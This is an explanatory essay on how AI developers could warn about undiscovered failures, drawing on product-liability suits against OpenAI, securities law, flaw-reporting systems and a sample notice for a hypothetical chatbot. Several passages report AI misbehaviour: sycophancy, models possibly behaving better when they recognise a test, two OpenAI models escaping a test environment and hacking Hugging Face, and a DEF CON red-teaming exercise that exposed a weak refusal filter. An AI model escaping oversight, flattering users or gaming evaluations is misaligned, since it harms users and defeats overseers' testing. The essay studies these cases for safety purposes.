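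The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. One claim is that the company never warned users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or could cause cognitive decline or behavioural addiction in teenagers. Although this is a strict liability claim, the state alleges that these were "known hazards" and that OpenAI "knew or should have known" about them. If the state can prove that, the court will not have to decide whether a company can defend itself by showing that a danger was unknowable.

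The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, the kind of claim Justice Broussard described. It also accuses OpenAI of inadequate testing, which would make it harder for the company to benefit from not having known.

By October at least eight states were suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They allege that the harms were foreseeable and that the company misled people about how well it tests ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. None of the states' allegations depends on a failure that nobody could have known about.

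OpenAI has argued in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument concerns what a company knows about a user, whereas an undiscovered failure mode is a gap in what it knows about its own product.

An early ruling against another company suggests that such claims can get past the first stage of a lawsuit. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that most of a mother's claims over her son's suicide could proceed, including failure to warn. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish what an adequate warning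 would have included.

### How securities law defines a meaningful warning

US securities law has a more developed test of whether a warning is meaningful. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot sue over a forecast that proves wrong if the company accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make the results differ. Courts have repeatedly held that boilerplate is not enough. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court let a case continue partly because the company might have left its warnings unchanged while its risks changed.

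The company does not have to predict exactly what will go wrong. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), another appeals court held that it can be enough to warn investors of risks similar in significance to the one that occurred. This approach suits undiscovered failures because it judges a warning by what the company could have written at the time. "Can make mistakes" would probably fail the test, but OpenAI's admission about unmeasured communication between its agents would have a better chance of passing.

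The comparison has limits. The law protects forecasts, not statements about present facts, and courts have found it misleading to warn that something might happen when it already has. It also deals with investors' money, not physical injury. A company that gave no warning can still win if investors fail to prove it actually knew its forecast was false, so even here ignorance can be a defence.

### What this encourages developers to write, and to look for

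Developers have good legal reasons to disclose failures they know about. If a company leaves out a warning, an injured person may not have to prove that they would have followed it. An opinion from the New Jersey Courts describes a presumption that workers heed adequate warnings, though the maker can try to rebut it. The chatbot experiments and the record of drug warnings give little support to this presumption, but it gives company lawyers a reason to mention every risk they can think of.

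In *Beshada*, the court compared a warning to a seat belt, which makes a car safer without making it less useful. The comparison works for one warning but not for hundreds, and a system card written mainly to avoid lawsuits could become as overloaded as many drug labels.

Disclosure can also help plaintiffs. Florida's complaint cites OpenAI's post about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Once a developer writes that its staff noticed a behaviour in testing, it can't easily claim that nobody knew. Its lawyers may therefore prefer wording too vague to show what the company knew.

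The law can even give a developer a reason not to look. Suppose a search costs $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a failure that would otherwise do $20 million of harm. On average it prevents $2 million of harm, so it is worth doing. Under *Beshada* the company would have to pay for that harm, so it would save money by searching. Under the later rule, it pays only if a court decides that the failure was knowable. If it expects a 60 per cent chance of that, its average bill without the search is $1.2 million, and searching still pays. At 30 per cent the bill falls to $600,000, and the company saves money by not looking. (This assumes that the company can fix whatever it finds and that every victim would win compensation. Many would never sue, which weakens the incentive under either rule.)

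Courts reduce the incentive not to look for failures by holding makers to an expert's standard and expecting reasonable tests. In Europe, a court will also presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. Skipping an obvious test is therefore legally risky. That incentive is strongest for unusual searches that no competitor runs, which may be the most likely to uncover failures nobody has imagined.

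Nobody appears to have shown that AI developers avoid tests for this reason. Developers also have other reasons to look for failures, including their reputation and concern for their users. Anthropic's search of its test transcripts for break-ins was very broad, but it began with incidents the company already knew about.

If a developer admits that it did not test for a particular risk, the admission might count in its favour under the securities rule. In a product liability case, however, it could be evidence that the developer had thought of the danger and released the model without checking.

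## What would a more useful warning contain?

A developer that accepts the legal risk of being frank still has to decide what to write. Suppose a company releases a chatbot called Larkspur 3. Four weeks later, the line under its text box reads, "Larkspur can make mistakes. Check important information." A better notice could cover how much use the model has had, what nobody tested, how much risk remains, one thing users can do about it, where to report a failure, and when the company last revised the notice. Some developers already publish parts of this, and some laws require parts of it, but other parts are only proposals.

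### How new it is, and what nobody tested

The company could state that Larkspur 3 has been public for four weeks and has had about 90 million conversations. This would mainly help a business that could stay with Larkspur 2 for now, much as people in the heartburn trial chose the older drug. The figure goes out of date with every update, and a large number of conversations is poor evidence against failures that users don't notice.

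California law already requires part of this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the report that accompanies a new frontier model to give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. The developer does not have to list what it left untested.

A developer can list what it tested and state that everything else is untested. It could not list every untested use, because the list would never end and would omit uses nobody had thought of. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction between denylisting, in which a company permits every use except those it has found unsafe, and allowlisting, in which it names the uses it supports and leaves readers to assume that it supports no others. They expect a mixture of the two to work best.

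Their view comes from an exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where organisers offered cash to anyone who found flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They first had to add intended uses to OLMo's model card, because they defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose. In *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) point out that a card with test scores but no stated purpose gives people nothing to report a flaw against. The new card deliberately claimed too much, presenting OLMo as suitable for all common uses, with a second model, WildGuard, to filter out harmful requests.

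Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and won $7,400. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, often because a report showed a single bad answer of a familiar kind rather than a pattern. One participant noticed that the card's claim was broad enough to include legal advice. OLMo gave it readily, and some of it was wrong or invented, so the organisers changed the card to rule out that use.

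Stating a purpose therefore gave outsiders something to test and led to a more specific warning. But the failure was not new, since lawyers had already submitted court filings citing cases that chatbots invented. The institute had also ruled out legal advice in another document, which participants had not seen. McGregor and colleagues believe the revised card makes such harm much less likely among responsible users, but they did not measure what users did.

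### How much risk remains

Failures also occur in uses that a developer has tested, so the notice needs an estimate of the remaining risk. Suppose testers gave Larkspur 3,000 descriptions of medical emergencies in English and it recognised them all. By the rule of three, the company could say that Larkspur probably misses no more than 1 in 1,000. A helpline expecting 2,000 emergencies a year could then plan for up to about two missed ones. The helpline would also need to know that this estimate assumes its callers describe emergencies much as the testers did, and that Larkspur did not behave better because it detected a test.

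That figure covers only a failure the company looked for. The company's history is a better guide to failures it didn't look for. Suppose that after each of its last five releases, somebody found a serious failure that the company had missed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, puts the chance of this happening again after the sixth release at (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86 per cent. Five releases are not many, and the company decides what counts as serious, so it should publish the list of failures too. But users would learn that another failure is likely, even though nobody knows what it will be.

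Figures like these are worth giving because people interpret phrases such as "low probability" differently. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that most consumers can understand numbers about drugs. It describes randomised trials of the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table that gives a drug's benefits and harms in figures. People who received the box understood more and made better-informed choices than people who received the standard information.

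Wang and colleagues also suggest showing gaps in the evidence, for example as empty cells in a standard table, but cite no test of the idea. The approach would suit AI well because a reader looking for a particular result would see that it was missing.

### One thing to do

If Larkspur often gives out-of-date prices, fees and deadlines, the notice could tell users to open the source before relying on any of these. The lamp seller could do this in a minute, and specific advice like this has helped people catch errors in other AI systems. But she may then check fees and trust everything else, so the company should not imply that fees are the only problem.

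### Where to report a failure

A reporting link may help more with undiscovered failures than any other part of the notice, although it mostly helps later users. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

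In 2025, Longpre and others proposed that companies accept reports of every kind of flaw, not only security holes, and protect outsiders who report them in good faith. FLARE-AI puts part of this proposal into practice with a single form that has six required fields and can be sent to many developers and databases at once. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting.

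Developers have said they need to know the exact version of a model and how the person was using it, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Larkspur's link could fill in those details automatically. Someone competent would still have to read the reports, or people would get unhelpful replies like those OpenAI sent Allan Brooks.

State laws create a separate channel for reporting much more serious events. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The public can also report through an online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. From January 2027, New York will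 require reports within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but California said this did not meet its threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself disclosed the hack and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In Europe, it filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The Act also has reporting rules for high-risk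 systems, but the main deadline for standalone systems to comply with the high-risk rules is now December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

A wrong fee or a flattering chatbot falls far below these thresholds. Even when a failure qualifies, California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, notes that California will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027. This might eventually supply some of the base rates that AI lacks, but Larkspur's users will not learn about Larkspur from it. SB 53 has a different aim, which Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe as gathering evidence for future policy.

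### When the notice last changed

A revision date helps readers judge whether a notice still describes the product they are using. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that documentation often stays the same when a model changes. Even updated documents may lack the detail users need to anticipate new behaviour, according to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025). Companies can do better, as OpenAI did when it expanded and corrected its GPT-6 Astra card in the weeks after release.

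A company could change the date without checking anything, so the notice should also list what is new. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a version history for system cards, with an example for a health assistant. The entry for version 1.3 records stronger protection against medical disinformation disguised as questions about popular culture, and links the change to an incident report. Someone who had used version 1.2 could tell from this entry which answers to doubt.

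### Two rewrites

Larkspur's consumer notice could read:

> Larkspur 3 is four weeks old. After each of our last five releases, people found a serious fault that we had missed. We tested this one only in English and Spanish, in conversations of up to 20 messages. It often gives out-of-date prices, fees and deadlines, so check them against the source before you use them. Report a problem. Updated 30 March.

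This warning leaves out the figure for medical emergencies because most people could make little use of it. The sentence about past releases conveys the residual risk instead.

A company building on the model needs more detail, and can use a table with visible gaps:

| What we tested | Wrong facts | Missed emergencies | Agreeing with a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, up to 20 messages | 240 in 12,000 | 0 in 3,000 | 18 in 1,000 |
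| Spanish, up to 20 messages | 90 in 3,000 | Not tested | Not tested |
| English, with a web browser | 60 in 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Everything else | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

> Larkspur 3 has been public since 2 March and has had about 90 million conversations. It missed none of the 3,000 emergencies in our tests, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1 in 1,000. This assumes your users write as our testers did and the model did not recognise the tests. The columns cover only failures we thought to look for. After each of our last five releases, somebody found a serious failure we had missed, in one case after seven months. We recommend running your own tests before launch for any "not tested" cell your product depends on. You can report failures through the link below, which records your version. We revised this warning on 30 March to add Spanish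 results for wrong facts.

A firm planning a Spanish health helpline would see at once that nobody had tested whether Larkspur recognises emergencies in Spanish. To get the same assurance as for English, the firm would need to test Larkspur on about 3,000 Spanish emergencies without it missing any. If the firm couldn't run that many tests, it could pass every caller with symptoms to a nurse.

### Would it backfire?

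McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a flaw can guide attackers before anyone fixes it. A list of untested areas could do the same, depending on what it includes. Criminals would gain little from learning that nobody tested Larkspur's medical advice in Spanish, but more from learning that nobody tested whether it refuses to help with weapons when asked in a particular language. Attackers can also try many languages with little effort, whereas a patient can't test a chatbot's medical advice. So the company could publish the ordinary gaps and share the dangerous ones only with regulators and trusted customers. SB 53 already lets developers redact their published reports for public safety or cybersecurity if they describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why.

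Length is a more serious problem for the consumer notice, which has 60 words, while the old line had seven. Few people will read that much under every answer. The company could show only the sentence about fees, next to answers that contain a fee, and link to the rest. It could then compare versions on randomly chosen users. Wang and colleagues recommend simple online experiments like this for drug information, because designers often guess wrongly how people will respond.

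A precise number can also give false comfort. Suppose half of the helpline's 2,000 emergency callers describe their symptoms vaguely, and Larkspur misses 1 in 50 of those. It would miss 20 emergencies a year, ten times the planned maximum. But a number is more useful than a word like "rare" because the helpline can find out if it is wrong. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of five or more misses in a year would be only about 5 per cent, so a fifth miss would be good reason to stop relying on the figure. This works only if the helpline learns of its misses, for example by having nurses review a sample of calls.

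The hardest objection is commercial. If Larkspur's maker publishes a table full of gaps and its rival publishes nothing, customers may conclude that the rival tested more. A single company can do little about this, but a law could require every developer to fill in the same table, so the rival would have to publish its gaps too. California might be moving in that direction. In November 2026, a report announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing. The announcement does not mention a table of untested uses.

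### Changing the product instead

Even a good warning doesn't help people who don't read it, but a developer can protect some of them by changing how it releases and runs the product.

Suppose Larkspur has a failure nobody has found, which would affect 1,000 people a day if everyone had the new version. The company needs a day to withdraw a model once it notices a problem. It could release the model to everyone at once, or to 1 in 100 users for the first week. The table shows how many people the failure would affect before the withdrawal is complete.

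| Release | Company notices after 200 cases | Company notices after 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1,200 | 1,020 |
| 1 in 100 users for the first week | 1,200 | 30 |

The staged release achieves nothing with weak monitoring. Only 70 people encounter the failure in the first week, so the company does not notice it and releases the model to everyone. Better monitoring alone achieves little, because another 1,000 people are affected while the company withdraws the model. Together, the two measures reduce the number of people affected to 30. A faster rollback would also help. If the company could withdraw the model in an hour, releasing it to everyone under weak monitoring would affect about 240 people instead of 1,200.

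None of those people would have to read or do anything, and nobody would have to predict the failure. But these measures still require some people to be affected first, and somebody to recognise what happened to them. A one-week trial would have missed a failure like the one that drew Brooks in over several weeks. Rolling back a model also brings back the old version's failures.

Refusal can protect even the first person who would have encountered a failure that testers missed. McGregor and colleagues suggest that if a company cannot judge reports of flaws in a particular use, it should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to decline it. Larkspur could decline to assess symptoms in Spanish and give the emergency number instead. That would protect callers from bad medical advice even if they hadn't read the notice. It would also deny Spanish speakers many correct answers, so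 refusal makes most sense where a mistake could be fatal and other help is available.

A developer that wants to block an untested use should not leave the decision to refuse entirely to the model that might fail. At DEF CON, the organisers discovered that when WildGuard detected a harmful request, their software sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made the system easier to trick.

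For everyday questions, making answers easier to check is usually better than refusing. If 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong and each check takes two minutes, the lamp seller would spend about 33 hours checking for every error she found. If Larkspur showed the relevant line from the marketplace's fee page beside its answer, and she could compare the two in ten seconds, she would spend under three hours. She might then check fees routinely, without a warning. This would protect her against any failure that produces a wrong fee, as long as the software copies the line directly from the page and the model does not write it.

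Developers that let people download a model, as the Allen Institute does with OLMo, have fewer of these options because they cannot recall the copies or watch how people use them. If somebody finds a failure a year later, they can publish a corrected model, but they still have to persuade people to stop using the old one.
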